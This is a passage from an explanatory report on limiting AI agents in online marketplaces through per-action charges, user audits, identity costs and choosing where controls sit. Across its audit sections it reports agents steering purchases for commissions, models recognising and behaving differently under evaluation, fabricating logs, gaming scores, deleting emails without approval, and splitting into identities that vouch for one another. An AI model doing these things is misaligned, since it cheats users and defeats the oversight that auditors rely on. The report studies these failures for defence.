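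A much smaller amount would stop flooding from spreading. If every action costs its owner p dollars, a flooding agent makes 10 − 1,000p dollars a day and a careful agent makes 4 − 5p. They earn the same amount when p = 6 ÷ 995, or about $0.006. The table again starts with 10 flooding agents and 90 careful ones.

| Price per action | Flooding agent's daily profit | Careful agent's daily profit | Flooding share after four rounds | Daily actions by 100 agents after four rounds |
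|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00 | $4.00 | 81% | about 81,000 |
| $0.002 | $8.00 | $3.99 | 64% | about 64,000 |
| $0.005 | $5.00 | $3.98 | 22% | about 22,000 |
| $0.006 | $4.00 | $3.97 | 10% | about 11,000 |
| $0.008 | $2.00 | $3.96 | 0.7% | about 1,200 |
| $0.01 | $0.00 | $3.95 | 0% | 500 |

The price here is the total the owner pays, so if tokens and tool calls already cost $0.005 per action, an extra charge of just over $0.001 is enough.

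Between $0.006 and $0.01, flooding is still profitable, and each flooding agent still takes 1,000 actions a day. Flooding becomes less common only because owners prefer to copy careful agents. Above $0.01, the average message loses money, so owners have a reason to stop flooding at once and new owners have no reason to start.

Prices also affect which messages agents send. A real agent's prospects vary, and at $0.006 a message it isn't worth contacting a seller for less than a 0.6% chance of earning $1. An agent that picks its targets well therefore gains an advantage over one that contacts everybody. Users with a good reason to act in bulk can pay to do so. The charity shop with 3,000 items could list them all in a day for $18.

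The charge needed to reverse flooding may differ from the charge that equals the harm. If each message cost sellers only $0.002, the Pigouvian charge would be $0.002, and flooding agents would still reach 64% of the population. Under Pigou's reasoning, this outcome is acceptable if owners really gain $0.01 for every $0.002 of harm. But some of a flooding agent's earnings may come from bargains that other buyers would otherwise have found, in which case the owner's profit is larger than the overall benefit.

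Measuring harm badly causes other problems. A flat charge of $0.006 per message would cost the agent that advertises a nonexistent sofa less than two cents. If the marketplace passes the money on to sellers, some may post tempting fake listings to attract paid messages. If it sets the charge too high, buyers may stop asking ordinary questions. Charging for one trait can also ruin another, as happened in the arithmetic market that charged for tokens.

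### A charge for every message on Canada's stock markets

Canada's market regulator, the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), had this last problem with trading algorithms. It monitors the country's stock markets in real time and recovers the cost from the industry. Its fees depended only on trading volume until April 2012, when it began charging for messages too, meaning every order that a trader placed, changed or cancelled, and every trade.

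Flanagan (2012) reported in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* that the regulator wanted its fees to reflect what drove its own costs. The charge was therefore ordinary cost attribution and did not try to price the harm that traders did to each other. In April it was about $0.00022 per message, plus $0.055 per trade.

Malinova and colleagues compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange, allowing for changes in market volatility. They classed 94 of the 3,516 trader identifiers as message-intensive, and these 94 sent 82% of all messages. The table gives simple averages. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%.

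| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 20.0 million | 14.6 million |
| Share of messages from message-intensive traders | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| Half the gap between the best buying and selling prices | 6.4 basis points | 7.0 basis points |
| Small investors' return within the day | −3.9 basis points | −6.4 basis points |
| Large institutions' return within the day on orders that traded immediately | 3.2 basis points | 7.2 basis points |

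Message-intensive traders cut their messages by about 30%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a drop of about 20% among high-frequency traders after the same change.

The charge fell mainly on traders who provided a useful service. Many appear to have been market makers, who keep offers to buy and sell open so that others can trade at any time. They have to revise these offers whenever news arrives, or someone will trade with them at an outdated price. Because the charge made revising more expensive, market makers revised less often and protected themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. This gap grew by 9% across the market.

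Small investors lost money mainly on their limit orders, which other traders were more likely to accept just before the price moved against them after the charge was introduced. When small investors traded immediately, they didn't pay significantly wider bid-ask spreads. Institutions paid wider spreads but earned more from trading immediately, so the charge moved money between groups as well as raising costs.

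The response was surprisingly large, given that the average message-intensive trader's 250,000 messages a day would have cost only $55 at the April rate. But nobody knew that rate in advance, because IIROC divided each month's costs according to each participant's share of activity, and a trader couldn't easily predict what everyone else would do. Malinova and colleagues think this uncertainty helps to explain the drop. The drop might be smaller if a marketplace announced the same price beforehand.

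IIROC billed exchanges and brokers, not traders. As Malinova and colleagues understand it, brokers passed the fees directly to their most active clients but charged small investors only through commissions. An agent's owner who pays a platform a flat subscription could be in the same position as those small investors. The platform would pay the charge for each message, so the owner would have no financial reason to replace a wasteful agent.

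The study covers one month before and one month after the change. It has no comparison group exempt from the fee, although message traffic on US markets showed no similar drop. It measures how traders changed their behaviour but doesn't track which algorithms their firms abandoned, so it is only indirect evidence about selection.

Canada's collection system would work poorly for AI agents, because most platforms have no equivalent of its mandatory identifiers and licensed brokers. The effect on market makers is more relevant, because a seller's agent that keeps its prices and availability up to date may act as often as a flooding agent, and a charge on every action would penalise both. A marketplace could avoid this by charging for messages to strangers but not for edits to an agent's own listings.

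### Arbitrage bots on cheap blockchains

Some blockchains already charge senders for the computation each transaction uses, measured in units called gas, but for years the price was too low to discourage flooding. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so each transaction uses resources on all of them.

Arbitrage bots look for an asset that is cheaper on one exchange than on another. On networks such as Base and OP Mainnet (also called Optimism), bots can't see other people's pending transactions, so they send transactions without knowing whether a price gap exists. Each transaction checks prices when it runs and trades only if there is a gap.

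Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examined this traffic in 2025. (MEV, maximal extractable value, is the profit available from the order of transactions.) One bot made about 350 failed attempts for every success. It earned $0.12 on its successful trade and paid a $0.02 fee. Each success used about 132 million units of gas, including the failed attempts, though the trade alone could have taken about 200,000.

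On OP Mainnet, spam bots used about 57% of gas and paid about 9% of fees. Base added 11 million gas per second of capacity between November 2024 and February 2025, and spam bots there used almost all of it. Some of the cost fell on outsiders. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, report that several companies that index blockchain data stopped offering free access for Base because of the volume.

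Flashbots attributed more than 80% of the spam on Base to two operators by grouping the programs that sent it by the address that received their profits. Operators kept changing the programs, so many different ones seemed to be responsible, but the profits often went to the same address. Investigators can therefore sometimes use payment records to identify an owner when account names don't help, but only if the owner collects the profits in one place.

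Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and transferred nothing. A bot could evade this test by transferring a trivial amount. Flashbots develops auctions that would replace this blind searching, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large.

*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) used a broader test, counting transactions that change nothing on the ledger except the fee. It found nearly 1.4 billion of them between September 2023 and July 2025, or 24% of transactions on Optimism and 37% on Base. Bots searching for profits caused 57% of these on Optimism and 68% on Base. Others came from phishing or from ordinary trades that failed because the price had moved. A charge aimed only at arbitrage bots would miss these other transactions, while a charge on every failed transaction would also fall on unlucky users.

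#### Why a higher price should reduce spam

Wang and colleagues model the spam with a rule of free entry, under which bots keep sending transactions until the next one would earn nothing on average. Suppose the opportunities in a block (a batch of transactions) are worth r dollars, each attempt costs c dollars, and the order is random. With S attempts, each earns r ÷ (S + 1) on average. Entry stops when this equals c, so

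number of attempts = r ÷ c − 1

If the opportunities are worth $1 and an attempt costs $0.01, bots make 99 attempts and spend $0.99. Doubling the cost of an attempt to $0.02 cuts traffic by about half, to 49 attempts, but bots still capture 98% of the arbitrage value, compared with 99% before. This version of the formula assumes the network has spare capacity and r stays the same.

Base provided a partial test when it introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February. The prices are in gwei, a small unit of the cryptocurrency ether. Each row compares equally long periods before and after a change in the minimum.

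| New minimum price | Change in spam gas | Change in other gas | Spam's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 gwei | −40% | +9% | 26.9% → 16.8% |
| 0.0005 gwei | −55% | +19% | 22.5% → 9.8% |
| 0.001 gwei | +104% | −6% | 5.7% → 11.6% |
| 0.002 gwei | +48% | −6% | 9.7% → 14.5% |
| 0.005 gwei | −20% | −3% | 11.8% → 9.9% |

Spam's share fell from 27% to about 10% overall and mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. The two rebounds show that other factors also affected spam. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more opportunities for arbitrage, which would raise r in the formula. On Arbitrum, another low-fee network, spam gas fell by 23% over 90 days when the minimum price doubled, while the simple formula predicts a 50% fall. Other gas fell by 16% over the same period, so the price increase may not explain the whole fall in spam gas.

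Base had earlier reduced its capacity, which works more like a rate limit on the whole network. Spam gas fell by 34% in the following month, but non-spam gas also fell by 24%. The first two price steps cut spam more and left non-spam use higher than before.

Networks can also charge for the computing capacity a transaction reserves rather than the capacity it uses, as the newer blockchain Monad does. Spam transactions tend to reserve a lot of capacity and use little of it when they fail, so this makes failed searches more expensive without anyone having to decide which transactions are spam.

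#### How far this applies to AI agents

The arbitrage bots closely resemble the flooding agents because both make many cheap attempts, rely on rare successes and leave other people to deal with the failures. A small price per attempt affects them much more than it affects someone who acts only a few times a day.

But selection among the bots seems to have been slow or incomplete. Pahari and colleagues found that most of the bots that searched for arbitrage this way on Optimism and Base lost money after the cost of failed attempts. Owners may have kept them running hoping for a large win, or new owners may have replaced those who gave up. The concentration of spam in two operators also fits poorly with a model in which anyone can enter and nobody makes a profit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that operators with better technology may keep an advantage. A price that drives out the average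 flooding agent could therefore leave the most efficient ones in place.

Blockchains also have a practical advantage over most websites, because a transaction can't run unless its sender pays. The second-hand marketplace would have to add a billing system or require a deposit before it could charge $0.006 for a message. Until then, the main cost of flooding is what agents' owners pay for model tokens, and that money goes to the model provider instead of the sellers. Each message costs the owner much more when a language model writes it than when a simple bot sends it, which may already be discouraging some flooding. As tokens get cheaper, the marketplace would need to raise its charge to keep the total cost of a message above $0.006.

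## Audits that users can carry out

A charge on messages does little to stop an agent that sends few of them and cheats the person it works for. Suppose a company owns an agent that buys bicycles and rents it out to shoppers, who are its users. The agent finds two equally good bicycles, at $120 and $150, and buys the more expensive one because its seller pays the company a $2 commission. The shopper gets a sound bicycle within budget, and the agent stays within every limit and cap. The shopper will learn of the commission only by checking what the agent did and whom it was working for.

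### What a user needs to see

| Record | What it could reveal about the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | Which searches the agent ran, which listings it opened and which messages it sent |
| Options it rejected | The $120 bicycle was among the results |
| Spending | $150 went to the seller, and a few cents to tokens and tools |
| Instructions it received | The company told it to prefer certain sellers, or a listing contained hidden commands |
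| Conflicts of interest | The seller pays the company $2 for each sale |

Conflicts of interest are the hardest to uncover, because a commission is an agreement between two businesses and need not appear in the agent's log. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that the United States has no specific requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts in AI agents. Federal guidelines on endorsements should in theory apply, but it is unclear whether regulators will enforce them against agents.

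The brief's main example is Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon merged it into a shopping agent that also draws on a customer's purchase history and voice recordings. Amazon doesn't tell users how this agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect the recommendations. The brief argues from Amazon's incentives and has no evidence that the agent steers anyone. It would be difficult for an outsider to establish whether it does.

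Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure would be enough, because it helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. They therefore want a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in sectors such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users against their interests, get consent before using their data for anything beyond the task, and ask before certain high-stakes actions. Somebody would still have to detect breaches. They doubt that private lawsuits could do this alone, since users can't see when they are being steered and each of them loses little.

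### Reading the log

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems for interface features that regulators could require. They found six:

- a visible trace of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's;
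- rules that the user sets, for instance about when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit;
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and whether the isolation still holds.

The trace and the editable memory come closest to an audit. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with features that companies have little commercial reason to build. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few show the state of the sandbox. Feng and colleagues catalogued features without testing whether they help people catch a misbehaving agent, and they recommend measuring the features' effects on users. Too much detail may overwhelm the reader, and a person monitoring the agent may stop paying attention.

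Some businesses already read such logs. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes an advertising agency, Rise, that has tested agents that buy advertising for a supermarket. Its software supplier, PubMatic, time-stamps every change an agent makes and stores the details. Staff can then ask why the agent made a change and reconstruct what happened. The log doesn't record what each step cost in model tokens, so staff estimate it from licence fees, total token spending and staff hours. Unlike most shoppers, Rise has employees whose job includes this checking.

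The time-stamped record of a change is better evidence than the agent's explanation of it. Feng and colleagues caution that the reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its action. The bicycle agent might write that it chose the $150 model for its better frame when it actually chose it because it was instructed to prefer sellers who pay. A user can test that explanation by checking whether the agent opened the $120 listing.

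The log can also be false. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's own audits caught models that fabricated records without telling the user. The company that runs an agent could also edit the log before sharing it. Users can partly guard against this by comparing the log with the marketplace's record of which listings the account opened, the seller's copy of the messages, and the payment provider's record of the amount. None of these records includes the instructions the company gave its agent, so the comparison could miss a hidden instruction.

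#### What a log gives away

A complete log is itself a privacy risk. An agent may read its user's email, calendar and bank balance to arrange a purchase, and the log puts all of this in one place. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several services can infer illness, financial distress or immigration status that the user never disclosed. The log may also contain the addresses and messages of sellers, who did not agree to an audit.

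Letting users read only their own logs limits the exposure of private information, and users who compare notes can share prices and counts instead of conversations. Other protections weaken the audit. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent regularly takes screenshots as it works but stops in watch mode. This keeps bank details out of the record, but it also leaves less evidence of the steps where a mistake could do the most harm, so the user has to rely on what they noticed at the time.

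### Setting a task with a known answer

A user can also test an agent without seeing its log or needing the company's cooperation. For example, a shopper might search the marketplace, note that the cheapest suitable bicycle costs $120, and then send the agent to find one. If the agent steers one purchase in five towards a paying seller, one test has a 20% chance of detecting this, five tests have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten have an 89% chance. One bad result could be a mistake, so the shopper should look for a pattern.

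Audits are difficult because models often recognise tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation does so more easily, because more capable models are quicker to notice synthetic data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a broader decline in oversight, based on the institute's tests of models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

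A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that test recognition inside the model was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit results are too favourable or too harsh.

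In one case, a safety test made agents look less safe than they were in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable real cases. The real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Infobae, all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

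The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they inferred the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions hidden in their materials. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming a correct or incorrect purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The findings are hard to generalise because the study covered six models and the match between test and real cases was approximate. The direction of the gap could also differ for other kinds of misbehaviour.

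Developers have responded by making tests more realistic and by relying on them less. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure around them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring of training and real use, and with adversarial audits that search for failures. A model can still recognize a simulation that starts from a real conversation if a simulated tool returns something inconsistent.

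Users have an advantage in testing agents because they can have the agent make a real purchase on the real website with their own money, so there are no simulated tools for it to notice. If they publish the task, though, the company can prepare its agent for it, so users need to keep varying what they ask for.

Checking ordinary use avoids the problem more completely. The shopper chooses a few past purchases at random and compares each with what was available at the time. Because the shopper chooses them only after they were made, the agent couldn't single them out for special treatment. This check requires a saved copy of the search results, since listings disappear once the goods are sold, and it may miss a failure that happens once in ten thousand purchases.

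### Pooling what users find

Most users don't buy enough to judge an agent on their own. If an agent steers 5% of purchases, someone who buys ten things a year has about a 40% chance of encountering it that year, and a single case looks like a mistake. Two hundred such users together make 2,000 purchases a year, about 100 of them steered. If nearly all of those went to sellers who pay commission, innocent mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

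Voluntary reports exaggerate the problem because people who feel cheated are more likely to write in. Rivals can also post false complaints as easily as the company can post false praise. Accepting only reports tied to a confirmed purchase makes false ones more expensive. Asking each participant to submit a random sample of purchases, good and bad, would give a better estimate of how often the problem occurs.

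Genasci Smith and colleagues propose an official version, in which companies would have to tell the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, about unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions. One of their examples is a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. A reporting duty would work better for conspicuous failures like this one than for steering, which the user doesn't notice and the company doesn't want to report.

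### Audits that only insiders see

Most safety checks are closed to users. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that the companies that build the models still do much of the testing internally. Outsiders who are given access can see far more than any customer could. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed that month with four independent assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may question the researchers and examine source code, training data and versions of models saved at different stages of training.

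One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

An inside audit can find a dangerous trait before the public uses a model, and the developer can then correct every agent built on that model at once. A regulator with legal powers could also ban an agent. But an audit of the model won't show a shopper whether the agent helping them buy a bicycle takes commissions, because that depends on the company renting it out. Users who audit an agent themselves can also stop paying for it, whatever the developer or regulator does.

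### Good agents, bad agents and lemons

Users who can't tell good agents from bad may end up with only bad ones. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'". Buyers who can't recognise a lemon, a car with hidden faults, will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers lower their offers again.

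Take two kinds of shopping agent. A good one compares every listing, costs its owner $7 a month to run and is worth $10 a month to a user. A bad one buys the first thing it finds, costs $2 and is worth $3. If 80% are good and nobody can tell which, users will pay up to the average value:

0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $3 = $8.60

At that price, a good agent earns its owner $1.60 a month and a bad one earns $6.60. If owners copy agents in proportion to profit, as in the flooding example, the good agents' share falls from 80% to 49% in one round. Users who learn of the new mix will pay only about $6.45, which is less than a good agent costs to run, so owners withdraw the good agents. Eventually only $3 agents remain, even though users would have been happy to pay for better ones.

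If users can see how each agent behaves, they will pay up to $10 for a good agent and $3 for a bad one, so owners make $3 and $1 respectively. The ratio of good agents to bad triples each round, and the good agents' share rises from 80% to 92% after the first round. Bad agents have lower fitness because users pay less for them or leave, even though no one has banned them or changed how they work.

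Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens had a similar flaw, since it paid the same for right and wrong answers.

#### What has to be true for users to leave

Knowing that an agent steers 5% of purchases is of little use to users unless they also know its rivals' rates. Users can already compare the underlying models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that measures models on 17 criteria, including how often a model gets a high score by breaking the rules instead of doing the task. That rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a table helps users choose a model, but two companies can rent out agents built on the same model, and only one of the companies may have instructed its agent to favour certain sellers.

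Switching also has to be easy. An agent that has learned its user's size, budget and taste is tedious to replace. If the agent wastes $3 a month and a replacement takes two hours to set up, a user who values their time at $18 an hour needs a year to recover the $36 of time spent switching. They would recover it sooner if they could transfer the agent's memory to a competitor.

Enough users must also check their logs. If a company earns $6 a month per user by steering purchases and an honest rival earns $4, the first company falls behind only after losing more than a third of its users. It can ignore the few who read their logs and leave, unless they publish what they find and others leave too.

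Even attentive users won't necessarily protect anyone else. A shopper who reads in the log that their agent sent sellers a thousand messages and got a good bargain has a reason to keep the agent, and perhaps to recommend it. Publishing the log could also spread the tactic, as accepted cheats spread in Vaid's experiments.

An audit can help against flooding only if sellers can use it. The marketplace could publish how many messages each agent sends per sale and how many complaints it receives, and let sellers block the worst agents. Today sellers may not know they are dealing with an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent typically logs in with its user's credentials, so it looks like the user to the seller.

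### How many actions to check

Nobody can check everything, but occasional checks can make cheating unprofitable. Cheating loses money on average when

audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating

The company in the bicycle example gains $2 from each steered purchase. Suppose an audit detects steering 80% of the time, and the company loses $50 when it is caught. Steering then loses money on average if users audit more than 2 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or 5%, of purchases. A loss of about $50 is plausible for a company that makes $4 a month from each user and loses a user for a year. The table shows how the required audit rate changes with the penalty and the quality of the audit.

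| Loss when caught | Detection rate | Share of purchases to check |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80% | more than 5% |
| $50 | 20% | more than 20% |
| $10 | 80% | more than 25% |
| $2 | 80% | no share is enough |

Audits by users are weak on penalties, because users can complain or leave but can't impose a fine. A company that only has to return its $2 commission when caught will still profit, even if users check every purchase. Pooling users' reports helps because the company can then lose many customers over one discovery.

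Owners don't have to do this calculation for the audit to work. Above the threshold, agents that steer earn less than agents that don't, so people keep fewer of them. The audits must be unpredictable, because an agent that can recognise the 5% of purchases that someone will check can behave well on those and steer the rest.

### When most alarms are false

Audits also accuse the innocent, and when misbehaviour is rare, these can outnumber the guilty. Imagine a marketplace with 1,000 agents, of which 5% are bad, and a test that is right 90% of the time for good and bad agents alike:

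- of the 50 bad agents, the test flags 45 and misses 5;
- of the 950 good agents, it clears 855 and flags 95.

Consider a population of 50 bad agents and 950 good ones, and an audit that flags 90% of the bad agents and 10% of the good ones. The audit flags 140 agents, of which only 45, or 32%, are bad. An operator who bans every flagged agent removes about twice as many good agents as bad ones. The ban still lowers the share of bad agents, but it is hard on the 95 honest owners.

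A second test of the flagged agents would remove most of the false positives if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about 40 of the 45 bad agents again and only about 10 of the 95 good ones, so about 81% of the agents flagged twice would be bad. Running the same model over the same log again would help less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a company can be penalized even when it is honest. Deterrence depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If 10% of audits of honest purchases wrongly cost the company $50, users must check more than 2 ÷ (0.7 × 50), or 5.7%, of purchases instead of 5%.

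Auditors often have to choose between reducing false alarms and reducing misses. When UK AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms, then used known examples of cheating to estimate how much the monitor missed. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Cutting false alarms is sensible when publishing a rate of cheating, but a shopper with $900 at stake might prefer more false alarms and fewer misses.

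### Letting another agent read the log

Few people will read thousands of log entries to check a bicycle purchase, but another agent could. Ma and colleagues, whose experiment with five overspending customer-service agents showed how a shared cap fails, also built an Auditor Agent that checks the record of a run for broken rules. They gave it the agents' messages, tool calls and results, along with the company's policies and permissions, but did not tell it which failure each scenario was meant to provoke.

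The auditor reviewed 100 runs from five workplace scenarios. The intended failure occurred in 44 of them, and the auditor reported a problem in all 44. It also had to cite the steps behind each finding and quote them exactly. Software could trace the citations to real steps in the record for 80 of its 81 findings. The same model, given a simple prompt for a free-text report, was nearly as good at noticing failures, but software could trace the evidence for only 42 of its 87 findings.

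Traceable evidence lets a user look up the relevant step instead of trusting the auditor. The finding can still be wrong, since an auditor can quote a step accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs where the intended failure did not occur. At least some of these problems were real. In one run, an agent told an employee that the personnel department had confirmed a move to another team, when the department had confirmed nothing. Ma and colleagues checked four such findings against the records and judged all of them genuine, and a second language model judged all 37 findings from these runs to be supported. These results are encouraging, but neither check gives an independent false-alarm rate. Failures occurred in 44% of all runs in this sample, far more often than they would in a marketplace where 5% of agents are bad, so a user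 there should expect a larger share of alarms to be false.

The results depended heavily on which model did the audit. With the same instructions and tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro also flagged all 44 failures and Kimi K2.6 flagged 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. Grok often reported that a run was clean before it had received the results of its own inspection commands. A user who saw only the verdict would have believed that the run had no failures.

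Each audit took about seven minutes and read roughly 300,000 model tokens, which would cost $0.30 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Auditing 6% of purchases would add about two cents to the average purchase, which is cheap protection against overpaying by $30 for a bicycle.

Ma and colleagues' auditor saw every agent's messages and the company's internal rules, but a shopper usually sees only one side of the correspondence. The company renting out the shopping agent would have to release the agent's instructions and the rest of the log. The shopper would also need an auditor from a different supplier, because a company that provided both could profit from steered purchases while deciding which of them to report.

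## Who applies the limits, and to whom

In the flooding example, the second-hand marketplace has set most of the rules so far. But an agent also depends on a model provider, usually a payment network, and often a gateway and a hosting company. Any of these could limit the agent, and so could a government.

### Six places to apply a control

| Who | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
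|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, model tokens and the account that pays for them | An account's use of its models | What the agent's messages cost other people; agents that use other models |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, and the job behind the call if someone has tagged it | Any of those calls, before it happens | Calls that go around it; harm to outsiders |
| Platform | What each account does on the site, and complaints about it | Messages, listings and whole accounts | Who is behind an account; what the same agent does on other sites |
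| Payment network | Purchases, amounts and the paying account | Payments | Anything the agent does without paying |
| Computing host | Processor time, network traffic and the paying customer | The server the agent runs on | Usually, what the agent is doing; agents on private machines |
| State | What companies report and what courts or regulators can demand | Conduct within its territory, through fines, bans and orders | Agents run from abroad; harm that happens faster than a legal process |

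A payment network would detect only the few purchases among a flooding agent's 1,000 daily actions, and none of the messages that waste sellers' time. It is much better placed to stop an agent from paying $900 for a bicycle worth $150. Payment companies have also begun to distinguish agents from people. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank each see that an agent made the purchase.

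A gateway has good information, but the agent's owner usually controls the gateway. An owner who profits from flooding has no reason to configure it to prevent flooding.

The marketplace has a stronger motive to set limits, because sellers may leave if the flooding continues. It can see the messages and hear the complaints, but only on its own site. If ten marketplaces each allow 100 actions a day, an agent that uses all ten can take 1,000 actions a day and earn $10.

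Computing hosts matter most for agents that copy themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest capping computing, cumulative spending and the number of agents to contain such copying. They place the problem at the edge of what the deploying organisation can manage. A host that could identify such an agent's rented server could still shut it down.

Only the state can compel all the others to act. But it usually relies on their records, and getting a court order takes much longer than it takes an agent to send a thousand messages.

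### One owner, many accounts

The marketplace's limit of 100 actions a day cuts a flooding agent's earnings from $10 to $1, but only if its owner has one account. An owner can split the operation across many accounts so that each stays within the limit, which is called identity splitting or a Sybil attack. If accounts are free, five of them earn $5 a day, more than the careful agent's $4. Ten accounts allow all 1,000 actions again and earn the original $10. Moltbook had far more agents than owners, which shows how readily people create identities when they are free.

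Suppose that each identity costs its owner c dollars a day. An account that earns $1 then keeps 1 − c dollars, so the owner beats the careful agent only with more than

4 ÷ (1 − c) accounts

| Daily cost of an identity | Daily profit per account | Accounts needed to beat $4 | Daily actions by those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | 5 | 500 |
| $0.25 | $0.75 | 6 | 600 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 9 | 900 |
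| $0.75 | $0.25 | 17 | 1,700 |
| $0.90 | $0.10 | 41 | 4,100 |
| $1.00 | $0 | No number is enough | – |

With a $0.50 fee, eight accounts earn only as much as the careful agent, so the owner needs more than eight to beat it. If the careful agent also pays the fee, it keeps $3.50, and eight accounts are enough. With a $1 fee, the owner never gains by splitting.

A fee slightly below $1 may drive out people who flood the site from a few accounts but leave a profit for anyone who can manage dozens. A surviving operation sends more messages than the original flooding agent did. The table doesn't account for the bargains eventually running out, but a marketplace that raised its fee gradually could still end up with fewer, larger flooders.

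The fee works because the limit turns it into a price per action. One dollar for 100 actions is one cent each, which is what an average flooding message earns. With a limit of 20 actions, a fee of $0.20 would have the same effect, and the careful agent, which needs only five actions a day, would pay 5% of its earnings instead of 25%. The charity shop with 3,000 items to list would pay $30 either way.

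These figures assume that the cost recurs every day. If a marketplace instead charges $1 once, when an account opens, and the account stays open for 100 days, the identity costs one cent a day, which deters almost nobody. To raise the cost to $1 a day, the marketplace would have to charge $100 upfront or close flooding accounts within a day.

A refundable deposit is less harsh. If the marketplace takes a $20 deposit, keeps it when it bans an account for flooding, and takes 20 days on average to ban one, the banned owner again loses about $1 a day. Faster detection allows a smaller deposit. Honest owners get their money back unless the marketplace bans them by mistake. If it relied on the audit described earlier, which flagged 95 good agents along with 45 bad ones, about two-thirds of the forfeited deposits would come from honest owners.

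Splitting one agent into several identities undermines audits as well as limits. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers several identities and has them recommend one another. Another agent checking the first one's reputation finds what look like many satisfied customers, and the few genuine complaints are hard to see among them. Any system that counts accounts, whether to limit actions or to measure trust, has this weakness.

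### What counts as one agent

A slightly modified copy of an agent (a fork) can escape a limit as easily as a bad record. If the marketplace identifies agents by their files, every fork gets a new allowance. Identifying agents by owner avoids this, but users who audit an agent also need to know its version, because the same company may rent them a different agent next month.

Helpers raise a similar problem. If the agent starts three helpers and each receives its own 100 actions, the owner has 400. Reid and colleagues advise that an agent created by another agent should generally have only part of its parent's permissions. Applied to rate limits, this means helpers should split their parent's allowance.

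*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise proposes that an agent's link to a legal owner extend to any agents it helps create. It also notes that agents may disappear and restart, which makes them hard to track over time.

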